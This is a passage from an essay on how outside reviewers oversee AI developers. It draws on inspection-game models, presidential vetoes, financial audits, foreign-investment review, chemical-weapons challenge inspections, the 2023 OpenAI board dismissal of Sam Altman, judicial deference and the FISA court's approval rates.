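In the bargaining model, the reviewer can see how much precaution the developer is offering. In practice, a developer could promise 6 and deliver 4, and the reviewer might find out only by checking. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) analyses this problem using drivers who might speed and police who might be watching, and extends the argument to regulated industries.

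Suppose a developer gains *g* by breaking a safety rule if nobody inspects it, and loses *P* if an inspection catches it. An inspection costs the reviewer *c*, and catching a violation is worth *b* to it. If the reviewer always inspected, the developer would comply. Inspecting would then waste money, so the reviewer would stop, and the developer would start breaking the rule. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both act unpredictably.

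If *q* is the chance of an inspection, a developer that breaks the rule can expect to gain (1 − *q*)*g* from escaping notice and to lose *qP* from getting caught. The expected gain and loss are equal when *q* = *g*/(*g* + *P*). If reviewers inspected less often than that, every developer would break the rule, and if they inspected more often, none would. Inspecting is just worth the cost to reviewers when the share of developers breaking the rule is *c*/*b*.

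Suppose breaking the rule is worth $10 million to a developer and getting caught costs it $90 million. Reviewers then inspect 10% of the time. If an inspection costs $1 million and a catch is worth $5 million to the reviewer, developers break the rule 20% of the time. The table shows what happens if lawmakers raise the penalty or make a catch more valuable to the reviewer.

| | Starting point | Higher penalty | More valuable catch |
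|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a violation | $90 million | $190 million | $90 million |
| Value of a catch to the reviewer | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Inspection rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Violation rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Violations caught per 100 releases | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Violations missed per 100 releases | 18 | 19 | 9 |

Tsebelis's surprising result was that the higher penalty halves the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. The penalty deters developers at first, but reviewers respond to the better behaviour by inspecting less, until breaking the rule is as tempting as before. He argued that to reduce violations, lawmakers should change the incentives of whoever does the monitoring.

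Both reforms in the table halve the number of violations that reviewers catch, but one leaves 19 violations undiscovered per 100 releases and the other leaves 9. An outsider who saw only the caught violations could not tell which reform had happened. The higher penalty makes the record look better, although slightly more violations go undiscovered than before.

The figures in the table also hold only if an inspection always finds a violation when there is one. If inspections find only half of violations, the violation rate at which inspecting becomes worthwhile doubles to 40%. If they find fewer than one in five, inspecting is never worthwhile in this example, so reviewers stop and every developer breaks the rule. A reviewer that found only 35.5% of violations, the success rate of the *AuditBench* agent using ordinary chat, would face a violation rate of about 56%. Better tools would therefore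 both catch more violations and deter more.

### Whether penalties really make no difference

Tsebelis's result contradicts an argument by the economist Gary Becker. As Spengler, a researcher at the University of York, summarises it, Becker held that the best way to deter crime is to combine the highest possible penalty with very little effort to detect it. Tsebelis replied that this works only if the chance of detection stays the same whatever offenders do.

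Tsebelis's own evidence was weak. He counted it in favour of his theory that studies had not clearly shown that harsher penalties reduce crime. But unclear results would also be likely if penalties had a modest effect that was hard to measure. Legal systems often raise penalties when crime is rising, as he acknowledged, and this could hide a real deterrent effect.

Critics also attacked the set-up. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco argued that the two sides should meet repeatedly, not once. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* objects in its title that people don't reason through the whole cycle of moves and countermoves, so they may just respond to the penalty. Tsebelis had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that the same equilibrium emerges even if each side only copies whatever has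 worked best so far. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that his broader criticism of policy analysis had "weathered the storm of commentaries".

The most useful objection for AI review is that a reviewer can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose a law or contract obliges it to inspect 11% of releases, whatever it expects to find. Breaking the rule then has an expected gain of $8.9 million from escaping notice and an expected loss of $9.9 million from getting caught, so the developer always complies. Tsebelis replied that a reviewer inspecting more often than the equilibrium rate would want to cut back once everyone was complying. That is true of a reviewer that decides afresh each time, but not of one that can't cut back, or one that wants to protect its reputation with developers it expects to deal with for years.

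Higher penalties help a committed reviewer. With a penalty of $190 million, it would need to inspect only slightly more than 5% of releases to keep every developer honest, and it would therefore catch nobody. To judge whether a record without catches reflects deterrence, an outsider should ask whether the reviewer must keep inspecting when it expects to find nothing, and whether it has done so.

### Evidence from presidents' vetoes

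These models show that a power can affect decisions even when it is not used. To find out whether a particular power does, researchers need to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The best-developed evidence concerns US presidents, whose preferences and threats are often public.

One approach is to see whether decisions change when the veto holder's preferences change. Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins did this for spending by Congress. According to Cameron and McCarty, the study found that the veto gave presidents a lot of power when they wanted to spend less than Congress did, but much less power when they wanted to spend more. The bargaining model predicts this difference. A president who wants a smaller budget can threaten to leave an agency with its fall-back funding, but a president who wants a larger one gains little from that threat, because the fall-back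 is even further from his aim than what Congress offers.

The same asymmetry limits an AI reviewer. A refusal is useful against a release the reviewer considers reckless, but it doesn't make the developer safer in other ways. If the developer keeps using the refused model internally, the fallback may be much riskier than a 10 on the scale of precaution.

In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann assembled 443 episodes of bargaining between presidents and Congress to test two models of veto threats. Cameron and McCarty say the results of this and related work strongly support the model in which threats win concessions. Cameron co-wrote both, so their assessment is not independent, but they also cite a study by other researchers that found strong support for the model in data from the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations.

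Other tests have gone less well. One study of how often Congress overrides vetoes found that two models fitted the data poorly. Cameron (2012), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, replied that the tests were at fault, because different models apply in different circumstances. He may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if any failed prediction can be blamed on the wrong circumstances.

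None of these datasets can show how much an AI reviewer influences a developer. Presidents have large staffs, a veto that everyone understands and regular opportunities to use it, yet Cameron and McCarty warn that researchers struggle to place presidents, Congress and existing policy on a common scale. The problem is worse with AI reviewers, because outsiders seldom know what the developer first planned or what the reviewer wanted.

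### Corrections to company accounts

Financial auditors' influence is easier to trace. Before an auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts, it lists the errors it has found and asks the managers to correct them. If they do, the company publishes the corrected accounts with a clean opinion. Someone who counted only unfavourable opinions would miss these corrections.

Researchers can sometimes recover the changes made during an audit by comparing the accounts that managers prepared beforehand with the ones they published, or by reading the auditor's list of proposed changes. This measures influence more directly than anything in the research on vetoes, because it shows the same accounts before and after review. An equivalent for AI would be to compare a dated draft of the developer's release plan, written before the reviewer saw it, with the plan the developer carried out.

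Such comparisons still leave out the errors the auditor missed. They also leave out anticipated reactions in the strict sense, since managers who expect an audit may keep better books or abandon a dubious accounting method before they write the first draft. An auditor who obtains few corrections may therefore have deterred many errors or missed many.

The count can also overstate influence. Managers who expect to bargain with their auditor could inflate a figure in the draft to have something to concede. Similarly, a developer could leave an easy safeguard out of its first plan and add it when the reviewer objects. The record would then include a condition imposed by the reviewer and met by the developer, but the release would be no safer than the developer had always intended.

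### Foreign investment in the United States

The US government's review of foreign investment provides a second sign of influence. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury Department, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Only the president can formally prohibit a purchase, and presidents rarely do. Companies much more often withdraw a proposed deal from review or accept conditions, such as limits on who may see sensitive data.

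As with the medical review boards, withdrawals can hide refusals. A buyer who learns that the committee intends to recommend a block has a strong reason to withdraw before the president makes a public decision. The committee can also ask for conditions, which are less drastic than a ban, so in the bargaining model it has more than one fallback.

The committee reports the number of withdrawn filings to Congress each year, but that number doesn't show how many deals the committee stopped. Companies sometimes withdraw a filing and resubmit it to give the committee more time, and the deal later goes through. Others withdraw because their financing collapsed or they received a better offer. To measure the committee's influence, a researcher would need to follow each deal to its outcome and find out why companies dropped the ones they abandoned.

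The number of conditions has a similar weakness. A buyer might have protected the data anyway, or the conditions might be too vague to enforce. The totals also omit investors who never made an offer, and so left no filing, because they expected the committee to object. The committee may have its greatest effect on these investors.

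## Why a reviewer who can refuse may still approve

A threat of refusal influences a developer only if the reviewer would carry it out. Reviewers usually know less than the developer, and they may have more to lose by refusing than by approving. Either problem can lead them to approve a release they have the right to block.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how someone can have the right to make a decision but little control over it. Their model has a superior and a subordinate, who here become the reviewer and the developer. Each tries to find out what the possible release plans would lead to. The reviewer succeeds with probability E and the developer with probability e. There are three possible results:

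- If the reviewer is informed, it picks the plan it likes best.
- If only the developer is informed, it proposes its own favourite. The reviewer approves, because it expects that plan to be better than nothing and could easily do worse by picking another one blindly.
- If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead.

The developer therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are the probabilities that the reviewer and the developer are informed. If the reviewer is informed 10% of the time and the developer 90% of the time, the developer decides in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, the reviewer decides in 10%, and there is no release in the other 9%. The developer thus has real authority over most cases, even though the reviewer has formal authority over all of them. American aviation regulators similarly depended on Boeing for much of what they knew about its aircraft.

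In this model, more investigation by the reviewer can backfire, because a developer that expects to be overruled has less reason to study its options. Suppose that e falls by one percentage point for every point that E rises. Suppose also that the reviewer values its own favourite plan at 100 and the developer's favourite at 60.

| How often the reviewer is informed | Reviewer decides | Developer decides | No release | Average value to the reviewer |
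|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 9% | 58.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 64% | 16% | 58.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 65.0 |

A reviewer that doubles its knowledge from 10% to 20% ends up slightly worse off, even before counting the extra work. It gains only when it learns much more.

This seems to contradict the inspection game in the previous section, where better inspections reduced violations. Aghion and Tirole explain that in an inspection game, both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, so more checking improves behaviour, whereas in their own model, nobody knows which plan is best until someone investigates. AI review involves both kinds of problem. A reviewer can inspect whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but perhaps neither side knows yet whether a new model is dangerous. Even so, a developer has its own reasons to look for dangers, such as avoiding lawsuits, so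 its effort might fall much less than in the table.

A power to refuse can also make the developer less open. Whenever the reviewer becomes informed, the developer gives up a 90% chance of getting its own favourite plan and is certain to get the reviewer's instead. It therefore does better by keeping quiet unless the reviewer's plan is worth more than 90% as much to it as its own. A developer that kept the final decision would not have this reason to hide anything, so a reviewer that can only advise may hear more than one with a veto.

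Deadlines weaken the reviewer further. Suppose a model is worth 60 a month to the reviewer under the developer's plan and 100 under a better one, and a reviewer who keeps looking finds the better plan after two months on average. Another month of checking loses 60 in use but brings an expected gain of 20 for each month left before a newer model replaces this one. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while more than three months remain, and the reviewer would immediately approve a model with a shorter life than that. The calculation leaves out catastrophic harm, which would justify a longer wait, but it shows why fast product cycles favour the developer.

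Reviewers may also approve because they got involved too late. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners are usually forced to approve if they wait for the finished document before starting work. Sharing the review can also weaken it, because each member of a committee may leave the investigation to the others. This is a risk for OpenAI's part-time Safety and Security Committee.

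A reviewer that rarely refuses may still have real authority. A well-informed superior may deliberately let minor matters pass to encourage initiative, and intervene only in serious ones. To tell this from rubber-stamping, an outsider would need to know whether the reviewer understood what it was approving.

### When refusing is worth the cost

Information alone isn't enough, because a reviewer who suspects danger must still decide whether to act. It should refuse if

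p × H > C

where p is the chance of harm it believes in, H is what that harm would cost the reviewer, and C is what refusing would cost it. The lowest chance of harm that justifies a refusal is therefore C/H.

The reviewer weighs the consequences for itself, which can differ greatly from those for the public. If a harmful release would cost the public $10 billion and a delay would cost it $100 million, the public should want a refusal whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. But the reviewer might consider the blame and regret from a disaster only four times as bad as the angry colleagues and lost work from a refusal. It would then approve any release with a chance of harm below 25%, including many that the public would want it to stop.

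When refusing has worse consequences, the reviewer also needs stronger evidence to refuse. Suppose the reviewer starts out believing that 2% of models are unsafe, as in World A. The last column below shows how many times more likely the evidence must be if the model is unsafe than if it is safe before the reviewer will refuse.

| Cost of refusing (harm = 100) | Chance of harm needed to refuse | Strength of evidence needed |
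|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 2.6 times |
| 25 | 25% | 16 times |
| 50 | 50% | 49 times |

If a test flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a flag raises the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe from 2% to about 16%. Given that result, a reviewer who loses 5 by refusing will block the model, while one who loses 25 will approve it.

Developers can affect how much disruption a refusal causes. A refusal after a company has announced a launch date and signed up customers is much more disruptive than an objection raised months earlier. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, in which a subordinate may start a project without permission and stopping it later causes a large loss, so the superior steps in only when a lot is at stake.

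### Who has to prove what

The result also depends on who must produce the evidence. After the test above, the reviewer's estimate is about 0.2% if the model passes, 2% if there is no clear result, and 16% if the test flags the model.

If the reviewer may refuse only when it believes the chance of harm is above 25%, it will approve the model in all three cases, so there is no point in running the test. If the developer must instead show that the chance is below 1%, only a pass is good enough, and the same inconclusive result now leads to a refusal.

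If 2 out of 100 models were unsafe, the stricter rule would on average let through 0.2 unsafe models and hold back about 10 safe ones, while the looser rule would release all 100. Which rule is better depends on how much harm an unsafe model would do. Holding back 10 safe products would be hard to defend if the risks were minor.

Putting the burden on the developer also helps an uninformed reviewer. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that a superior who knows only that some projects are harmful can withhold approval until the subordinate discloses information ruling those projects out. A reviewer can likewise use its formal authority to obtain facts it couldn't have found itself. This works only if the reviewer can verify what the developer discloses, since otherwise the developer could simply claim its plan is safe.

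OpenAI's committee appears to be in this stronger position, because its contract is to give it an approval right. But in practice the burden can shift back to the committee if it has to justify every delay to executives who have already planned a launch. A lack of evidence will then favour release.

### One drastic sanction or several milder ones

A power may be a poor threat if using it would do a lot of damage. Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986), in *Of Manners Gentle*, interviewed senior officials at 96 Australian agencies that regulated business. They grouped the agencies by how they enforced the law and called one group "benign big guns", which had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, the Broadcasting Tribunal could cancel television licences, and some regulators could shut down oil rigs. A consumer group's lawyer described the tribunal's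 approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

Grabosky and Braithwaite thought that business could not ignore the powers behind a regulator's raised eyebrow, but they left open whether the raised eyebrow really changed companies' behaviour. Their evidence came mostly from the regulators themselves and did not measure how well companies complied, so it does not show that raised eyebrows worked because of those powers.

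Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, explains why a regulator whose only sanction is drastic may be weak. Taking a television station off the air is so extreme that it is politically impossible for all but the worst offences. Stations know this, so the threat has little credibility for lesser offences.

His solution is a pyramid of sanctions, an idea he developed further with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. The regulator begins with persuasion. If the company still doesn't comply, the regulator moves on to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, a temporary shutdown and finally the loss of the company's licence. It returns to cooperation when the company starts cooperating again. Most cases should end near the bottom, because the company can see that the regulator might really take each further step.

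The refusal rule shows what milder sanctions would add to AI review. Suppose the reviewer again loses 100 if harm occurs. Blocking the release removes all of the risk, but the reviewer loses 25 by doing so. Limiting the release to trusted users removes 70% of the risk for a loss of 5, and requiring extra monitoring removes 30% for a loss of 1. The reviewer chooses whichever option leaves it best off.

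| Chance of harm | Reviewer that can only block | Reviewer with all three options |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Approves | Approves |
| 3% to 10% | Approves | Requires monitoring |
| 10% to 25% | Approves | Limits the release |
| 25% to 67% | Blocks | Limits the release |
| Above 67% | Blocks | Blocks |

The milder options make the reviewer act on risks as low as 3%, but they also make refusals rarer. When the risk is between 25% and 67%, the reviewer settles for a limited release that leaves 30% of the risk in place. This is worse for a public that would have preferred a block. Graduated sanctions therefore help mainly if most dangerous models look only moderately risky during review, or if the reviewer must escalate when limits fail.

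Braithwaite adds that regulators should rely heavily on persuasion in industries where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, which describes AI. He also insists that they keep the severe sanctions, because companies have less reason to listen when regulators cannot punish them.

The evidence for the pyramid is encouraging but incomplete. On his web page *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite lists studies that he considers evidence that the approach works, though he is not a neutral judge of his own theory. One of them, a 2016 review of research on corporate crime, found that most individual measures had little effect but that combinations deterred offending. This supports having several tools, but it doesn't show that using them in order of severity matters.

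### An inspection that nobody has requested

Any member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, including undeclared sites, but no state has ever done so. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

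The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

In the treaty's early years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it, and Cuba accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection, probably because asking is risky for the accuser. A request is a public accusation that could damage relations and lead the accused state to demand an inspection in return. If inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the evidence had been moved, the accused state could claim to have been cleared.

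The most serious test came in Syria, where the United States and its allies launched air strikes after a chemical attack on the town of Douma in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The Arms Control Association (2021), a Washington think tank, later urged the treaty's members to set a precedent for using this power.

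The OPCW still investigated without challenge inspections. It ran less formal missions in Syria and also worked on cases in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Its director-general describes the challenge inspection procedure as designed for a different political environment. States used milder options that had fewer drawbacks for them, much as the reviewer in the table preferred to limit a release.

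It is harder to argue that the unused power deterred cheating. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the 2018 chemical attack in Douma. If so, the prospect of a challenge inspection did not deter Syria, which had joined the treaty in 2013. It may have deterred other governments without anyone knowing.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

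OpenAI's board did use its most drastic power, and the result shows how damaging that can be. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and nobody had formal authority to overrule it.

Within three days, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed their letter. By 22 November the company had agreed to take Altman back under a new board, and only Adam D'Angelo remained of those four directors. D'Angelo later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

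Microsoft and the employees had real authority here because they could make the board's decision worthless by leaving. They didn't need to know more than the board, as they would in Aghion and Tirole's model. Many employees also had money at stake, since they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The dismissal was not a refused release. The law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired to investigate, found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers but had not expected to destabilise the company. In terms of the refusal rule, the directors had badly underestimated C.

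The dispute was also about what the board had been told. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board didn't know enough to intervene earlier and in smaller ways.

The board's refusal seems to have failed because of how the board acted, though future reviewers could conclude from the episode that refusing is hopeless. The board gave almost no public explanation, so employees had no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and their own interests. It also chose a measure that threatened the whole company. A documented request to delay one model would be much easier to make and to accept, and Kolter testified that the company did not push back on the two that his committee made.

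### Checking the paperwork

A reviewer who has little information and much to lose by refusing can still look busy by checking documents. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits in general tend to drift toward this kind of checking.

He starts from the problem that people want assurance about things that are hard to observe, such as the quality of teaching or medical care. Auditors can't observe these directly at a reasonable cost, so they check whether the organisation has its own systems for controlling quality. The organisation then creates records that make it easy to audit. An audit can therefore confirm that procedures exist without anyone learning whether they work.

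Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. An organisation might set up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit might make people's work worse, as they concentrate on whatever leaves a record. An AI developer could produce a signed risk assessment for every model, and a reviewer could confirm each signature without asking whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous model. Coast, a medical review board, came close to this when the one condition it set was a more readable consent form.

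Reviewers often have good reason to check a developer's testing and record-keeping systems, because they can't repeat every test themselves. Good records also let a later investigator find out who knew what. But it is dangerous to treat those records as proof that the model is safe.

Another reply is that audits can affect more than paperwork. The economist Benjamin Olken tested this in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. The government told some villages in advance that it was certain to audit them, when the usual chance was 4%. Engineers then dug up samples of the finished roads to estimate what the villages had really spent. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. But officials' relatives got more of the jobs on the audited projects, so some of the self-dealing may only have changed form.

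Power identified a real tendency, but Olken's result is good evidence that it isn't inevitable. Planting known faults for AI reviewers to find would help show whether the tendency affects them.

### Whether unused powers decay

A reviewer's power to refuse may weaken if it goes unused for years. Lawyers call the loss of a law's force through long disuse *desuetude*. Most legal systems are reluctant to treat a written power as lapsed for this reason, but constitutional scholars, including Adam Vermeule in *The Atrophy of Constitutional Powers* (2012), have studied powers that remain valid on paper but have become almost impossible to use.

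Canada's constitution, for example, lets the federal government strike down provincial laws. The government did so 112 times between 1867 and 1943, but has not done so since. In 1981 Canada's Supreme Court observed that the power still existed in law but had, for practical purposes, fallen into disuse. The legal scholar Richard Albert argues that a constitutional provision can lose its binding force when political leaders knowingly leave it unused for long enough and publicly reject it.

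The refusal rule suggests how this happens. When everyone expects a power to remain unused, using it looks like an abuse, so refusing becomes harder. The reviewer then needs stronger evidence to refuse and does so even less often, which strengthens the expectation. Canada's record also means that frequent past use doesn't protect a power indefinitely. A developer's staff may remember two delays for a few years, but probably not for decades.

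Powers can still be used after years of disuse, though. In 1996 the US Congress passed the Congressional Review Act, which gave it a fast way to overturn new federal regulations. It used the act only once in the first 20 years, against a rule on workplace injuries in 2001. Then it overturned 16 regulations in 2017 and 2018. Congress had rarely used the act because presidents can veto its votes to overturn rules, and they would normally defend their own agencies' rules. The act became useful when a new president and Congress both wanted to undo the previous administration's work. Years of disuse had not made the power illegitimate, because the conditions for using it had been absent.

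A reviewer can lose the practical ability to act while keeping the legal power to do so. The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, and in the year to July 2025 it ran a workshop for 16 people and a field exercise in which 13 inspectors worked with live chemical agents. But inspectors can normally stay for only seven years, which makes it hard to retain experience, and 51 of its 193 member states had yet to name the points where a team could enter the country. A reviewer of AI developers could lose its ability to refuse in a similar way if it had never worked out who would tell the developer to stop, on what evidence and how quickly.

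Having to approve every release does not fully protect a reviewer from this decline. Every act of the British Parliament needs the monarch's assent, which the monarch gives many times a year. No monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708, and officials now treat assent as a formality.

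## How courts have deferred to the officials they review

American judges have been able to set aside acts of government for more than two centuries, and for most of that time they have upheld far more than they have struck down. They have also explained their decisions in public, which makes their deference to officials easier to study than that of auditors who review AI developers.

### Thayer's rule

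James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, made the classic argument for judicial deference in 1893. In *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law*, he argued that a court should disregard a statute only when legislators had made a mistake "so clear that it is not open to rational question".

He reasoned that a legislature can't pass a law without first deciding that the constitution allows it, so the constitution must give legislators the first say on what it means. Constitutions are also vague enough for sensible people to disagree about them. A judge should therefore ask whether a reasonable legislature could have thought the law constitutional, even if the judge thinks it isn't.

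A judge might think each of ten statutes is 80% likely to be unconstitutional but accept that a reasonable person could disagree. Under Thayer's rule, she would uphold all ten, even though she expects eight of them to be unconstitutional. An AI reviewer that followed the same rule would approve a model whenever a competent developer could have thought it safe. Outsiders could conclude from its approval only that the developer had not been unreasonable.

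Thayer also wanted voters to understand how much harm the courts leave legislatures free to do, so that voters would hold legislators responsible for it. A developer may similarly take less care if everyone relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes. But this defence of deference works only if the public knows how much the reviewer leaves to the developer.

Thayer presented his rule as what American courts had long practised, but that history is doubtful. Moyn and Stern (2025) call its basis "stylized and highly selective". Law & Liberty's *Why Thayer is Clearly Mistaken about Judicial Restraint* argues that he misunderstood early cases in which judges said they would strike down only laws that clearly contradicted the constitution. The rule might still be good, but its supporters can't claim that courts had already tested it for a century.

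### Counting the early refusals

The usual account is that the Supreme Court struck down only two federal statutes before the Civil War ended in 1865. The Court rejected part of a law on its own jurisdiction in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) and the ban on slavery in northern territories in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857).

Whittington (2009), in *Judicial Review of Congress Before the Civil War*, shows that this count is far too low. He searched the text of every Supreme Court opinion, read about 9,000 that looked relevant, and found 62 cases between 1789 and 1861 in which the justices ruled on whether a federal law was constitutional. They struck down or narrowed the law in about 20 of these cases (32%), compared with 25% over the Court's whole history.

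Earlier lists missed most of these cases because the Court seldom declared a whole provision void. More often it refused to apply the law to the parties in the case and left the text in place. No one was required to keep a tally, either. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the Constitution requires Congress to record presidents' vetoes but has no such rule for courts.

Dating the start of judicial review to *Marbury* was also a mistake. Whittington (2022), in *The Judicial Review of Congress Database, 1789-2022*, lists two earlier cases. Treanor (2005), in *Judicial Review Before Marbury*, looked at state and federal courts together and found more than six times as many early cases as the leading history.

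The new totals depend on what is counted, and Whittington accepts that scholars can reasonably disagree about whether to include refusals to apply a law in a single case. He could correct the record only because the Court had published its opinions. Nobody could do the same for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because it keeps its proceedings confidential.

Whittington concludes that the Court never seriously obstructed an important policy that an active majority in Congress wanted, so the recount does not show that the early Court was a bold reviewer. In an unreported case of 1794, probably the Court's first refusal, the two sides had arranged a friendly lawsuit to settle a question about veterans' pensions, and Congress had already replaced the law. Even in *Dred Scott*, leaders of both established parties had made clear that they wanted the Court to settle the question of slavery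 in the territories. A reviewer can therefore refuse a third of what it examines without blocking anything that matters much to the people it reviews.

### Whether the Supreme Court resists those in power

The political scientist Robert Dahl had made a similar argument about the Court's history up to 1957. In *Decision-Making in a Democracy*, he counted 86 provisions of federal law that the Court had struck down in 167 years. To see whether these decisions had frustrated the people in power, he looked at the 38 cases in which the Court ruled within four years of the law's passage, when the majority behind it might still be in office.

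Dahl classed 23 of the 38 as major policy, and Congress and the president eventually reversed the Court's policy in 17 of those. Most of the other six are hard to classify, because the majority was breaking up or the law was about to expire anyway.

Dahl's explanation was that presidents choose the justices. A new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint about two in a four-year term, and presidents rarely appoint people who oppose their main policies. Franklin Roosevelt's fight with the Court in the 1930s was an exception, which Dahl attributed to bad luck because Roosevelt had to wait four years for his first appointment.

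If Dahl is right, a reviewer can lose its independence without anyone pressuring it, because the people under review only need to influence who fills its vacancies. He also thought the Court's main job was to make the governing coalition's policies look legitimate. An AI developer could value a reviewer for the same reason, and would then lose little by giving it a veto.

Dahl's own cases show that a refusal can matter even when it doesn't last. Congress banned child labour in 1916, but the Court blocked two versions of the ban and did not accept a new law until 1941. Many children grew up working in the meantime. Blocking a dangerous AI model for even one year could be valuable if it gave people time to prepare.

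Dahl's method also misses laws that Congress never passed because it expected the Court to object. The Court has also become harder to overrule since he wrote. In *Citizens United* (2010), it struck down limits on what companies could spend on elections, and Congress has not managed to restore them. Dahl could reply that the majority that passed those limits in 2002 was no longer in power by 2010. That reply would make his theory harder to disprove but less useful, because he could then say of almost any law the Court blocked for good that the majority behind it had already lost power.

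### The surveillance court's approval rate

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide whether the US government may secretly monitor people it suspects of working for foreign powers. The Chief Justice chooses the court's 11 members from federal judges, and they normally hear only from the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)*.

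*Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists about 38,000 applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court between 1979 and 2015. The court rejected 17 of them in whole or in part, about one in 2,200, and none before 2003.

In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that these figures were misleading because they covered only final applications. Walton (2013) said the government normally sends a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff reviews the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge then signals whether the application is likely to succeed. The government can add information, accept a narrower order, ask for a hearing or drop the application, in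 which case the official statistics don't count it.

Walton's staff had begun to count these changes, and found that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September 2013. EPIC's table lists changes to only 34 of 1,588 applications, or about 2%, for all of 2013. Walton warned that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

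He also wrote that his court had a lower approval rate than the judges who review ordinary police wiretap applications, who turned down only 5 of 13,593 between 2008 and 2012. By EPIC's count, though, his court rejected 3 of about 8,400 applications in the same years, which is practically the same rate. The comparison shows that very high approval rates are normal where judges hear only one side, but not that either group of judges was careful.

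Texas Public Radio (2013) observed that the letter could show that judges read applications closely or, less flatteringly, that the court worked closely with the government's lawyers, whom its staff sometimes met two or three times a week. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO, a technology magazine, that the 24.4% figure was "practically useless" unless people knew what kind of changes the court had demanded.

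Since 2016 the government has published figures for draft applications as well as final ones. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for 2025.

| Applications in 2025 | Final applications for electronic surveillance | Drafts, including physical searches |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Approved as submitted | 242 | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | None reported | 15 |
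| Denied in full | None reported | 3 |

The court refused no applications by one count, but by another it refused 7% in whole or in part and changed another 32%. The second count includes as denials the applications that the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them, which the first count leaves out.

### What the judges could not see

Both counts leave out mistakes that the court failed to notice. The FBI suspected that Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, was working with Russia, and four applications to monitor him turned out to contain many such mistakes. A different judge approved each application, the first in October 2016 and the three renewals in 2017.

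In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013, or that he had told the agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. It also kept using allegations from a former British spy, Christopher Steele, without disclosing that Steele's main source had contradicted parts of them. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

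Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the agents handling the case meant to mislead anyone, but he called their explanations unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications had not established probable cause.

The judges had little chance of finding these problems. Horowitz's team examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people, while each judge had the application and the government's answers to questions. A judge can notice that an application is vague or asks for too much, but not that the FBI has left out a fact.

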